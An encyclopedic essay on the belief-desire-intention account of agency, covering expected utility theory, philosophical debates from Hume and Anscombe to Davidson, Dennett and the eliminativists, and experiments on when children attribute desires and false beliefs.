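# Beliefs, desires and intentions as an account of agency, and whether decision theory can derive it

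## What beliefs, desires and intentions are, and how they explain an action

The belief–desire account of agency explains what an agent does by combining how the agent takes the world to be with how the agent wants it to be. Many versions add intention, a commitment to a course of action. People explained themselves and one another in these terms before anyone had a theory of doing so, and they still do every day. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all built on this practice. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stephen Stich gave the name "belief-desire thesis" to the expectation that a psychological theory of human behaviour will make substantive use of the concepts of belief and desire. He counted Freud and Hume among those who would endorse it.

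The scheme is popular, but its status is less clear. It may be just a convenient way to describe agents, or it may capture what goes on inside them. It may also follow from what acting well requires, in which case the division between beliefs and desires would have a basis outside human psychology.

### The everyday scheme

A woman picks up an umbrella on her way out because, she says, it might rain and she doesn't want to get wet. Her answer gives a belief and a desire, and Colin McGinn uses the same case in *Belief, Desire, and Action* to show why the explanation seems to need both. Wanting to stay dry will not make her take the umbrella unless she also believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief will not make her take it unless she wants to stay dry, since she might prefer to get wet.

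A belief is a state that represents how things are and counts as mistaken if they are otherwise. A desire is a state that sets how things are to be and moves the agent to bring that about. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, while desires function to make the world fit them. If the woman feels sure of rain and the day stays fine, her belief is mistaken. If the umbrella blows inside out and she gets drenched, her desire to stay dry is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

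"Belief" and "desire" are broader here than in ordinary talk. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts everything that motivates an agent as a desire, from bodily cravings to moral principles. Someone who refuses a fourth slice of cake because it will make him sick might say that he acted against his desires, but in this sense his wish not to be sick is also a desire. If the woman carries the umbrella because she promised her sister to keep a borrowed coat dry, keeping that promise is one of her desires too. Beliefs in this sense don't require language. Schwarz points out that many animals have an inner representation of their surroundings that a theorist can usefully treat as beliefs.

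### Where intention comes in

Philosophers disagree about whether the woman also has an intention that is distinct from her belief and her desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three forms that intention takes. The woman may intend on Sunday night to take the umbrella on Monday, she may pick it up with the intention of staying dry, and she may pick it up intentionally rather than by accident along with a coat.

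The philosopher Donald Davidson at first thought that belief and desire were enough to explain intention. He held that the "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature, plus a belief that this action has it. On this view, picking up the umbrella with the intention of staying dry is just picking it up because one wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. Davidson later saw that this account leaves out intentions that nobody has acted on yet. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for a belief and a desire to explain.

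A person can have beliefs and desires that would explain either of two incompatible actions. In the lecture notes *Intention*, Stephen Butterfill imagines someone who wants more money and believes that a new job would bring it, but who also wants to take it easy today and believes that not getting a new job today would allow that. Deliberation typically ends when the person forms an intention, which then controls what he does. An intention is therefore a commitment to a course of action, which settles what to do and guides later planning. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of agency around this commitment. Once the woman has decided to take the umbrella, she can stop thinking about the weather and choose a bag with room for it. A person can intend only what she can do, so the woman can want sunshine tomorrow but cannot intend it.

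### Degrees of belief and desire

An agent who believes it might rain may think rain is barely possible or almost certain, and whether the umbrella is worth carrying depends on how likely the agent thinks rain is. Decision theorists therefore replace belief with credence, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. They replace desire with utility, a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome.

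Labels such as "good" and "bad" can't replace numerical utilities because they don't show how good or bad an outcome is. Schwarz gives the example of a mushroom that is either delicious or deadly. Death and hunger are both bad, so with only these labels, eating looks better than refusing because it offers some chance of a good outcome, while refusing guarantees a bad one. If a good meal has a utility of 1, hunger −1 and death −100, and the agent's credence that the mushroom is safe is 0.8, then the expected utility of eating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, far worse than the −1 of staying hungry.

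That calculation is the general recipe. List the acts open to the agent, and the states of the world that the agent does not control. Each act, in each state, leads to an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of credence(state) × utility(outcome of the act in that state)

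The rule of maximising expected utility tells the agent to choose an act for which this sum is highest. For the umbrella, let the utilities be these:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Carrying the umbrella is a slight nuisance, so it has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains and she gets wet. If p is the woman's credence in rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 × p + 10 × (1 − p), or 10 − 10p. This is less than 8 when p is greater than 0.2. At a credence of 0.3, for example, it is 7, so she should take the umbrella even though she thinks the day will probably stay dry.

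Weighting outcomes by probability avoids the bad choices that come from considering only the worst one. A cautious person who considered only the worst outcome, a soaking, would carry an umbrella on any day with the faintest chance of rain. Schwarz gives an example in which this policy does more harm. A farmer's hundred sheep have drunk contaminated water and will die without an antidote, which fails for about one sheep in a thousand. The worst possible outcome is that all the sheep die, whether or not they get the antidote, so worst-case reasoning gives the farmer no reason to treat them.

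The recipe works only if the act does not influence which state obtains. Schwarz describes a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states and notices that not studying is more fun in either case. The reasoning fails because studying affects whether the student passes. The umbrella case meets the condition, since carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

Which act is better depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, 10 for a dry walk without it and 0 for a wet one. Carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are changed to 4, 8 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order of preference, but leaving the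 umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The zero point and the size of the unit make no difference to the choice. Multiplying every number in the table above by 3 and adding 5 leaves the threshold at 0.2.

Contemporary decision theorists usually read utilities as measures of preference rather than as amounts of pleasure or money. They can prove that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility.

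### One action, many explanations

The arithmetic explains why the woman carries the umbrella, but a neighbour who sees her carrying it cannot infer from that alone what she believes and wants. Perhaps her credence in rain is 0.3 and a soaking is worth 0 to her. Perhaps her credence is only 0.1, but she has just recovered from pneumonia and a soaking is worth −20. Going without the umbrella is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), which is again 7. Carrying it is the better choice by the same margin in both cases.

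These two are only examples. If w is the utility of getting wet and the other utilities stay the same, carrying the umbrella is better whenever p × (10 − w) is greater than 2. The neighbour who sees the umbrella can infer, at most, that the product is above 2. A strong belief that it will rain and a mild dislike of getting wet can meet that condition, as can a weak belief and a strong dislike.

More evidence can help distinguish these two possible women. Suppose that both hear a forecast giving a 0.15 chance of rain, and both accept it. For the woman who values a soaking at 0, going without the umbrella is now worth 8.5, so she leaves it behind. For the convalescent, going without is worth 5.5, so she takes it. This test works only because the forecast fixes the credence independently of the choice. When neither the credence nor the value is fixed independently, an observer has to infer both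 together. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set up the task this way for their model of human observers in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

### Choosing again and again

The umbrella example has involved a single choice so far, but most agents choose repeatedly and learn something between choices. In these problems, a history is everything the agent has observed and done up to now. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each history. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum of these numbers over time.

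Suppose the woman looks at a barometer every morning, and her reward for each day is the figure in the umbrella table. It rains on six days in ten when the needle has fallen and on one day in ten when it has risen. Going without the umbrella averages 4 on falling days, so carrying it is better, and 9 on rising days, so leaving it is better. The best policy is short enough to write on a card by the front door. She carries the umbrella if the needle has fallen and leaves it if the needle has risen.

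Neither the chance of rain nor the value of staying dry appears on the card. A lodger who knew nothing about barometers could follow it and do exactly as well as someone who had worked it out. But after the pneumonia, a soaking counts for −20, going without the umbrella on a rising day drops to 7, and the best policy is to carry it every day. Someone who keeps the chances and the values separate can change one value and recalculate the policy, while the lodger needs a new card.

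### Three questions that people run together

Different disciplines use the scheme for different purposes. Philosophers use it to explain actions and also to justify them, since the woman's reason may be good or bad. Psychologists study how people use it to understand and predict each other. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models an observer who watches someone move about and infers what that person wants, believes and can see. Computer scientists use it to design agents, giving a program a record of its surroundings, a set of goals and a store of plans it has committed to. Economists use it to model choice, and many of their generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how people ought to choose. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, a chapter on economic models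 of choice, contrasts these with generalisations in chemistry, which are not claims about how molecules ought to behave.

With so many uses in play, it is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

Whether people describe agents in terms of beliefs and desires is a question about the people giving the descriptions. They might explain the behavior of both toddlers and thunderstorms this way, and they would be wrong about the thunderstorms.

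*Do agents work this way?* This question is about whether the woman's behaviour is produced by something in her that keeps track of the weather and something else that carries the wish to stay dry. McGinn doubts that all action has this structure. He says that when he flexes his index finger, he has a desire to flex it but no belief about the means. If he is right, not every action comes from a belief paired with a desire, though observers may still attribute the missing belief to the agent.

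*Does good action require it?* The answer would apply to any agent, including agents quite unlike people, and it depends on what "good" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal standard, on which an agent's attitudes must fit together and whether each one is reasonable is a separate question. A woman who is convinced during a drought that rain is coming does well by that standard if she carries an umbrella, but badly if she is judged by how her mornings turn out.

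People use the same expected utility formula to recommend choices, to explain how people decide, and to predict choices whatever the mechanism behind them. These uses are easy to confuse. A formula can accurately predict who will carry an umbrella without describing how they decide. Expected utility theory also makes wrong predictions in many real situations, but that does not settle whether people should follow it.

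Schwarz reports the idea that having certain beliefs and desires is, very roughly, acting in a way that would make sense in light of them. This would bring the first two questions close together, because there would be no further fact about inner parts that could make a description wrong. The umbrella is an awkward case for this idea, since the same act makes sense in light of at least two incompatible pairs of belief and desire. A defender can reply that the idea applies to the whole pattern of what the woman does and would do, including what she would do if she heard the forecast. How well this reply works depends on whether the whole pattern singles out one pair.

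### What it would take to derive the division

A derivation of the division between beliefs and desires must start from premises that do not already contain it. The rule of maximising expected utility does not provide one, because it starts with credences and utilities as separate quantities. A better starting point would mention only behaviour, such as which options an agent prefers to others or which policy earns the highest score.

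An argument's premises can contain the division between beliefs and desires without using those words. A reward function, for example, already specifies how things are to go, which is half of what a desire does. An argument that starts from a reward function and arrives at desires therefore has part of its conclusion in its premises, though it may still derive beliefs without presupposing them.

Suppose someone proves that an agent can always reach the best policy by first estimating the chance of rain and then choosing in light of that estimate. That would be a substantial result, but it wouldn't rule out an agent that follows the card by the door, because the card prescribes the same actions. To show that a good agent must keep the estimate separate from the choice, the proof would need a further premise about something other than which actions are best, such as a limit on memory or the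 prospect that the agent's goals will change.

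## Philosophical arguments for two kinds of mental state, and the objections

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Philosophers now defend a later version of his view, the Humean theory of motivation, on which a belief cannot produce an action without a separate desire. If the theory is true, every action needs both a belief and a desire, so the division between them is more than a convenience.

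Much of the resistance to the Humean view comes from ethics. When someone believes that she ought to keep a promise, the belief seems able to motivate her by itself. A Humean has to say either that it motivates her only with the help of a desire, such as a wish to do what is right, or that her moral conviction is not a belief.

### Direction of fit

The most influential modern argument for the theory is in Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It uses an idea that philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe imagined a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, which he should correct, but the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can't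 fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

Anscombe used the lists to compare a person's knowledge of his own intentional actions with an observer's knowledge of them. Frost (2012) notes that readers usually understand her distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance in terms of "direction of fit". A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world. A desire is like the shopper's list, and the world should come to match it.

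Smith wanted something more exact than a metaphor, so he described how the two states behave. Suppose a woman believes her coat is dry and also wants it to be dry, and then feels a wet sleeve. Her belief will tend to disappear, but her desire will tend to persist and will dispose her to hang the coat by the fire. In general, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p.

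Smith argues that having a reason that moves one to act partly consists in having a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and being in such a state is desiring. So any reason that moves someone to act includes a desire. Smith adds that it also includes a belief that the action would achieve what the person desires.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise. If "desire" means any state that the world must fit, the premise is true by definition, and a moral conviction that moved people to act would count as a desire as well as a belief. If "desire" means something narrower, Smith needs evidence that nothing else can play the same role. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same volume of *Mind*, praises Smith's paper for clarifying the debate but denies that its arguments settle the central issue in the Humean's favour.

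Smith's description also has trouble with exceptions. A father may see overwhelming evidence of his son's guilt and still believe that he is innocent. Other people stop wanting a thing as soon as they find they can't have it. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a normative account, which avoids this problem by describing what the states ought to do instead of what they tend to do. On this account, the father's belief ought to give way to the evidence even if it never does. This handles the exceptions well, but it is less helpful for learning how agents work, because we can't infer how a state actually behaves from how it ought to behave.

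### States that seem to have both directions

A woman who believes that adultery is wrong might give up the belief if she met a good enough argument against it. While she holds it, it also seems to move her to be faithful. Philosophers use the word "besire" for a state that would be both a belief and a desire. Smith thinks the idea is incoherent, because when a person perceived that not p, a besire that p would have to tend both to disappear, as a belief does, and to persist, as a desire does.

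Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, answers that the two directions can concern different things. The woman would give up her belief that adultery is wrong in the face of reasons to think it is not, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. A single state can have both tendencies without being incoherent.

Smith can still appeal to depression, which he thinks can remove all of a person's motivation to act on her moral outlook while leaving the outlook intact. If so, the outlook and the motivation are separate states. Bromwich objects that depressed people only report the same moral beliefs as before, and she cites clinical studies in which depression distorts people's thinking as well as their motivation. This weakens Smith's example but does not refute it, because someone with an unduly bleak view of her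 future may still sincerely believe that she ought to telephone her mother.

Bromwich's larger claim is that every belief has both directions of fit. She describes a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, later says she didn't realise any marine turtles were dying out, and has no expectations about what an article on flatbacks will report. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. Bromwich concludes that a belief disposes a person to act as if its content were true.

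A Humean can accept all of this. A conservationist and a smuggler who expects the price of shells to rise will do different things when they act as if flatbacks were endangered. The belief affects what both of them do, but its effect depends on what each wants. Even Margot's shake of the head is odd only because, as Bromwich stipulates, she has no desire to be dishonest.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to have a belief or a desire is to be prone to act, think and feel in a certain pattern across many situations. Someone who believes that gold is more valuable than molybdenum will swap molybdenum for gold, approve when others do the same, and feel happier to receive gold. Someone who *wants* gold more than molybdenum will do nearly all the same things. If the two attitudes consist only of these patterns, which largely overlap, then philosophers have exaggerated the difference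 between them.

How much this threatens the division depends on the kind of belief. Schwitzgebel agrees that believing that something is so and wanting it to be so are very different states. The overlap is between wanting something and believing that it would be *good*, and the woman's belief that it will rain is not a belief about what is good. Even a belief about what is good can conflict with a desire. A mother may think it impartially better that rescuers save two strangers' children than that they save her own, and still desperately want them to save hers. Schwitzgebel would say that "better" has several senses, and that in the sense that matters most to her, she does not think it better to save the strangers' children. The philosopher David Lewis offered a mathematical proof that desires cannot in general be beliefs about what would be good.

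### Reasons as causes

Even if an action needs both a belief and a desire, philosophers can still disagree about how the two relate to it. In the early 1960s many philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that they took causal explanation to involve laws, and thought that giving someone's reasons instead shows how the action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour.

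Davidson attacked this consensus in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that reasons justify actions, at least in the thin sense that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, and that they do so only under some descriptions of what the agent did. For example, a man flips a switch, and in doing so he turns on the light and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. This is one action, but his wish for light explains why he turned on the light, not why he alerted the prowler.

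Davidson objected that a reason can justify an action without being why the person did it. He borrowed the example of a driver who raises his arm near a turning. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, so he has a reason to raise it. But he may have raised it to wave to a friend, in which case he did not act *because* of that reason. Davidson argued that the obvious way to account for the "because" is to say that the belief and desire the driver acted on caused him to raise his arm. This can be true even if nobody knows a law connecting reasons with arm movements.

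Davidson can also answer McGinn's example of the flexed finger. In *Belief, Desire, and Action*, McGinn attributes the whole belief–desire picture to an overgeneralisation from means–end reasoning. But the belief in Davidson's "primary reason" need not concern means, so Davidson could still say that McGinn believes he is flexing his finger.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson's view, causalism, is now the dominant position in the philosophy of action, and people often regard it as an obvious truth. But Davidson himself described a problem for it in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His belief and desire would justify the act, in the thin sense, and they caused it, but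 he did not let go intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains deviate outside the body, as when a gunman misses his victim but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the victim to death. Requiring events to unfold roughly as the agent planned might rule out this case, but it doesn't rule out the climber's, where the deviation occurs between his attitudes and the movement of his hands. Davidson thought it wouldn't help to add that the belief and desire made the climber want to loosen his grip, because that want could also have loosened it by unnerving him. Attitudes have to cause an action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

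Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a person acts when the movement is under his guidance as it occurs, regardless of what happened before it. A climber who meant to drop his companion would loosen his fingers further if the rope snagged on them, but one whose hands had merely gone slack would not. This proposal is promising, but it replaces the analysis of a concept with a claim about a control mechanism, and we need evidence about the climber to show whether he has that mechanism.

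The climber's belief and desire led to a movement in the wrong way, but a belief and a desire can also fail to lead to any action. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a law that if a person wants something, believes that a certain act is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and knows how and is able to do the act, then the person does it. Davidson complained that nothing shows a want to be "overriding" except that it overrides. He also pointed out that someone can have the want and the belief and never put them together.

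### Inner causes or a way of interpreting behaviour

Davidson's argument suggests a realist view, that beliefs and desires are states inside a person that cause her to act. Jerry Fodor gave the boldest version of this view. He held that the brain contains something like sentences, and that whether a sentence is a belief or a desire depends on its role in thought and action.

Hunter argues in *The Nature of Believing* that believing is a condition of the whole person, which this picture mistakes for an object inside her. If a woman believes that a streetcar stops at Garden Avenue, it makes no sense to count her believings of this as we would count her lungs, just as it makes no sense to ask how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had. For Hunter, to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of a possibility.

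Hunter may be right about the counting, but causes need not be countable things. A man's height is not an object inside him, but it can still make him hit his head on a beam. Hunter sees this and also claims that believing something changes only a person's reasons for exercising her powers and dispositions, not the powers and dispositions themselves. The driver at the turning is a difficulty for this view, because if he has two reasons to raise his arm and acts on one of them, something must make it true that he acted on that one.

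Interpretivists also reject the search for inner objects, and they have a positive account of what takes its place. On their view, an agent has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them makes good sense of its behaviour. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of treating things the intentional stance. It works as follows:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
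3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts from physical make-up and the laws of nature, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is for. We can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, but this adds nothing to what an engineer knows from the design stance. With people, the intentional stance makes prediction much easier. In one of Dennett's examples, an eavesdropper hears a woman on the telephone and learns from her side of the conversation that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that within the hour a car will pull up with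 two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics would need to follow a vast number of particles to make the same prediction, and would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous.

Dennett concludes that the pattern is real, much as a centre of gravity is real though nobody will find one by cutting an object open. His critics think this leaves out something important. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast stored table. It is as easy to interpret as a person, yet it seems to have no thoughts. The table would be far too big to build, and Dennett gives this more weight than Block does. But if the machine is even possible, successfully interpreting a system does not guarantee that it has any particular inner organisation.

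Stich also objected that the intentional stance assigns agents the beliefs they ought to have, although people are often irrational. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand miscounts the change. If we assume that he believes what he ought to believe, we cannot tell whether he is confused about the price, the coin or the subtraction. Dennett replies that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief the boy has. A realist would object that this is the fact psychologists are trying to discover.

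### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Anyone interpreting the lemonade seller has the same problem as the neighbour, who cannot tell from the umbrella alone what the woman believes and wants. The rival explanations can also be far stranger than a weak or strong belief in rain. The woman may want to stay dry and believe umbrellas keep people dry, or she may want to get soaked and believe umbrellas attract water.

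In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis asked what would rule out the second pair. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in any circumstances, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does, and both umbrella pairs satisfy it. Another, a principle of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what a person with his evidence and upbringing ought to. Nobody who has used an umbrella has grounds to think it attracts water, so charity excludes the second pair.

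Davidson relied on similar constraints. He held that a norm of rationality governs every attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions, so that a creature whose attitudes made no sense together would not have attitudes at all. Lewis was confident that the constraints would single out one solution, and said that finding two perfect solutions would show that philosophers had missed a constraint. Davidson accepted that more than one solution could satisfy the constraints, and compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

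Neither Lewis nor Davidson was an interpretivist in Dennett's sense. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states with typical causes and effects, and Davidson thought that they cause actions. One can believe in inner causes and still hold that constraints of rationality fix which beliefs and desires they are. But these constraints limit what anyone can conclude from a successful interpretation, because an interpreter who assumes from the start that people act sensibly given their beliefs and desires will find that they do partly because of that assumption. Researchers who put the intentional stance into mathematical form face the same difficulty.

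### The case against beliefs and desires

Eliminativists think there may be no beliefs and desires to assign. Churchland, whose proposed law Davidson had criticised, argued in 1981 that the everyday scheme is a theory built from laws of that kind, and that the theory is probably false. He argued that it had barely improved in over two thousand years of use, that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, and that it does not connect with neuroscientists' findings. He expected it to be abandoned, as alchemy was.

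Critics answer that people use the scheme to explain and predict action, not sleep, and that the eavesdropper's forecast of two guests and a bottle of wine is hard to match by any other method. Some also accuse eliminativists of refuting themselves, since they appear to believe that there are no beliefs. This is a poor objection, which Churchland compared to arguing that someone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit must be wrong, because without one he would be dead and unable to argue.

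In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich relies on a principle that he finds at work in much of psychology, which is that whatever explains a person's behaviour must be something that an exact physical replica of the person would share. He imagines that technicians make a replica of him. Stich believes that he has drunk a bottle of 1962 Château d'Yquem, and he has. When asked whether it has drunk one, the replica also says yes, but it has only just been made and has never tasted wine. Stich's belief is true and the replica's is false, so by the ordinary way of telling beliefs apart, they are different beliefs. But by the principle, the same psychological state explains both answers. Stich concludes that many beliefs, as people ordinarily describe them, cannot explain behaviour.

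Stich concedes that this is a tension and not a strict contradiction. Someone who thinks beliefs exist can reject the principle, or say that Stich and the replica share an inner state that is a true belief in one and a false belief in the other. On either response, both men still have one state that represents the past and another that makes them want to answer the question. The argument is about how to identify beliefs, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between beliefs and desires.

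William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon made the most concrete case against everyday beliefs in 1990. They started from a point that also mattered to Davidson, that a person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. She may go there for only one of these reasons, so her beliefs must be separable enough for one to be active while another is idle. They then trained a small artificial neural network to sort sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", into true and false. The network succeeded, but no part of it stored any one sentence, because every connection helped to encode all of them. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, its connections had different strengths throughout, so the two networks had no identifiable part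 in common that stood for dogs having fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the everyday kind.

The conclusion is conditional, and a network trained on sixteen sentences is weak evidence about human memory. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that although the connection strengths may be tangled together, the patterns of activity that a network produces as it runs can fall into clusters that correspond to recognisable categories. Interpretivists have a quicker answer, since they never required beliefs to have separate locations.

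The experiment is also limited as evidence about the division between beliefs and desires, because the network had no goals. It shows that a system can store many pieces of information without keeping them separate from one another, but not whether a system that also has goals would keep all its information separate from those goals. A brain could mix everything it knows together in one store and all its aims together in another.

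Arguments about concepts cannot settle what is in that brain. They can show that a state is not a belief if it isn't answerable to evidence, or that an agent has no desires if its behaviour makes no sense in light of any aims, but these links hold for anything that has beliefs and desires. Davidson recognised this limit in his own work. He wrote that a law of action will go on looking true by definition as long as it mentions beliefs and desires, and that a law that could turn out to be false would have to state its conditions in physical or behavioural terms. To learn whether the woman with the umbrella has one state for the weather and another for the wish to stay dry, someone has to change the first and see whether the second stays the same.

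## Experiments on how people attribute beliefs and desires

A neighbour of the woman with the umbrella will probably explain her behaviour by her beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside her. Psychologists have tested when children begin to attribute to others desires and beliefs that differ from their own, and whether adults attribute beliefs and desires systematically enough for a mathematical model to predict their judgements.

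### Broccoli and crackers

An infant who hands over a toy when someone reaches for it may be responding only to the reach, not to the person's desire for the toy. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, designed a task in which the reach didn't show which food the experimenter wanted. Each child tasted crackers and raw broccoli, then watched an experimenter taste both. For half the children, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and for the other half she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Nearly all the children preferred crackers themselves.

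The sample was 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months, but 68% of the younger group and 30% of the older group gave her nothing. The most informative children are those who had seen her enjoy the broccoli and then gave her food. Seven of the eight 14-month-olds among them gave her crackers, while 18 of the 26 older children (69%) gave her broccoli. Most of the mistakes among these 18-month-olds came from the younger half, who did no better than chance.

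A child might also hand over broccoli just to see the happy face again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the 14-month-olds could have done the same and didn't, and that the children laughed at the disgusted face and paid it more attention. Their answer is reasonable, but it rests on a few dozen children, and Hobbs and Spelke (2015) say that the wider evidence about when children understand other people's desires is conflicting.

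### Maxi's chocolate

Testing whether a child understands belief is harder. A child who predicts that someone will look for an object where it actually is may be thinking only about where the object is. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner avoided this problem with a story about a false belief. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and while he is away his mother moves it to a drawer. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. None of the children aged 3 to 4 answered correctly for both of two such stories, while 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9 did.

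Many researchers repeated the task with variations, and *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 experimental conditions. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right half the time at 44 months and about 75% of the time at 56 months. Children who guessed would be right about half the time, so the youngest children were not guessing; they expected Maxi to go where the chocolate actually was.

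Children made the same mistake about themselves. In another version of the task, a child sees a crayon box, says that it contains crayons, and opens it to find sweets. A young child who is then asked what she thought was in the box before she opened it tends to answer "sweets". Wellman and colleagues found that children were as bad at attributing a false belief to their earlier selves as to someone else. This counts against the idea that children know their own beliefs directly and only have trouble working out other people's.

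Children seem to understand differing desires before they understand false beliefs. In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), Henry Wellman and David Liu gave seven tasks to 75 children aged between 2 years 11 months and 6 years 6 months, and used the results to build a scale of difficulty. The easiest task on the scale is about desires, and false belief comes later. In the desire task, as worded in Success for Kids with Hearing Loss' *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014), the child says whether she would rather have a carrot or a cookie, hears that a toy figure called Mr. Jones prefers the other one, and predicts which he will choose.

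Comparing these two tasks is not quite fair, because Maxi is wrong about something, while Mr. Jones only wants something different from the child. A fairer comparison is between the desire task and another task on the scale, in which two people believe different things and the child doesn't know who is right. Children find this harder than the desire task but easier than false belief. So the delay comes partly from the idea of belief itself and partly from the idea that a belief can be mistaken. Wellman and colleagues suggest that belief is harder to understand because a child can think of a desire as an inner urge towards something in the world, but must think of a belief as a person's picture of the world, which may not match it.

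### Disputes about the age

Some researchers think children don't yet understand false beliefs at four. When there are only two places to look, a child can get the right answer with the rule that anyone who didn't see the move will get it wrong. If there is a third box that never held the chocolate, this rule isn't enough, because there are two wrong places. According to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021), studies with more than two locations show that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until they are 6 or 7. The objection applies broadly, since 98% of the conditions that Wellman and colleagues collected offered only two answers. But results with three boxes vary widely with small changes in procedure, so they don't yet establish a later age.

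Others think children understand false beliefs well before the age of four. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants already expect people to act on false beliefs. Each infant watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes, and then the toy moved to the other box without the adult seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it, as if they were surprised that she was looking in the toy's new location. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) places this experiment in a wave of studies that measured looking or spontaneous helping instead of asking questions.

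If infants understand false beliefs, something else must explain why three-year-olds fail the Maxi task. One proposal is that people attribute their own belief to others by default and must suppress that default to attribute a different one, which young children cannot reliably do. Wellman and colleagues doubt explanations of this kind, because if one were right, easier versions of the task should remove young children's errors. Telling the story as a deliberate trick on Maxi nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer, but it helped older children as much as younger ones. Still, the youngest children in their data were 30 months old, so the analysis cannot show what infants understand.

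Perner and Ruffman offered a simpler explanation of the infant results. Baker and colleagues describe it as an appeal to learned associations between agents, objects and scenes. An infant who has seen the adult, the toy and the first box together may look longer when the adult reaches for the second box because that combination is new. This explanation would less obviously explain the results of *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), in which toddlers watched agents open boxes for a protagonist who wanted a toy. When the agents had seen the toys move, the toddlers preferred the agent who opened the box with the wanted toy. When the agents had not seen the move, the toddlers preferred the agent who opened the box where the toy used to be, even though this did not help the protagonist.

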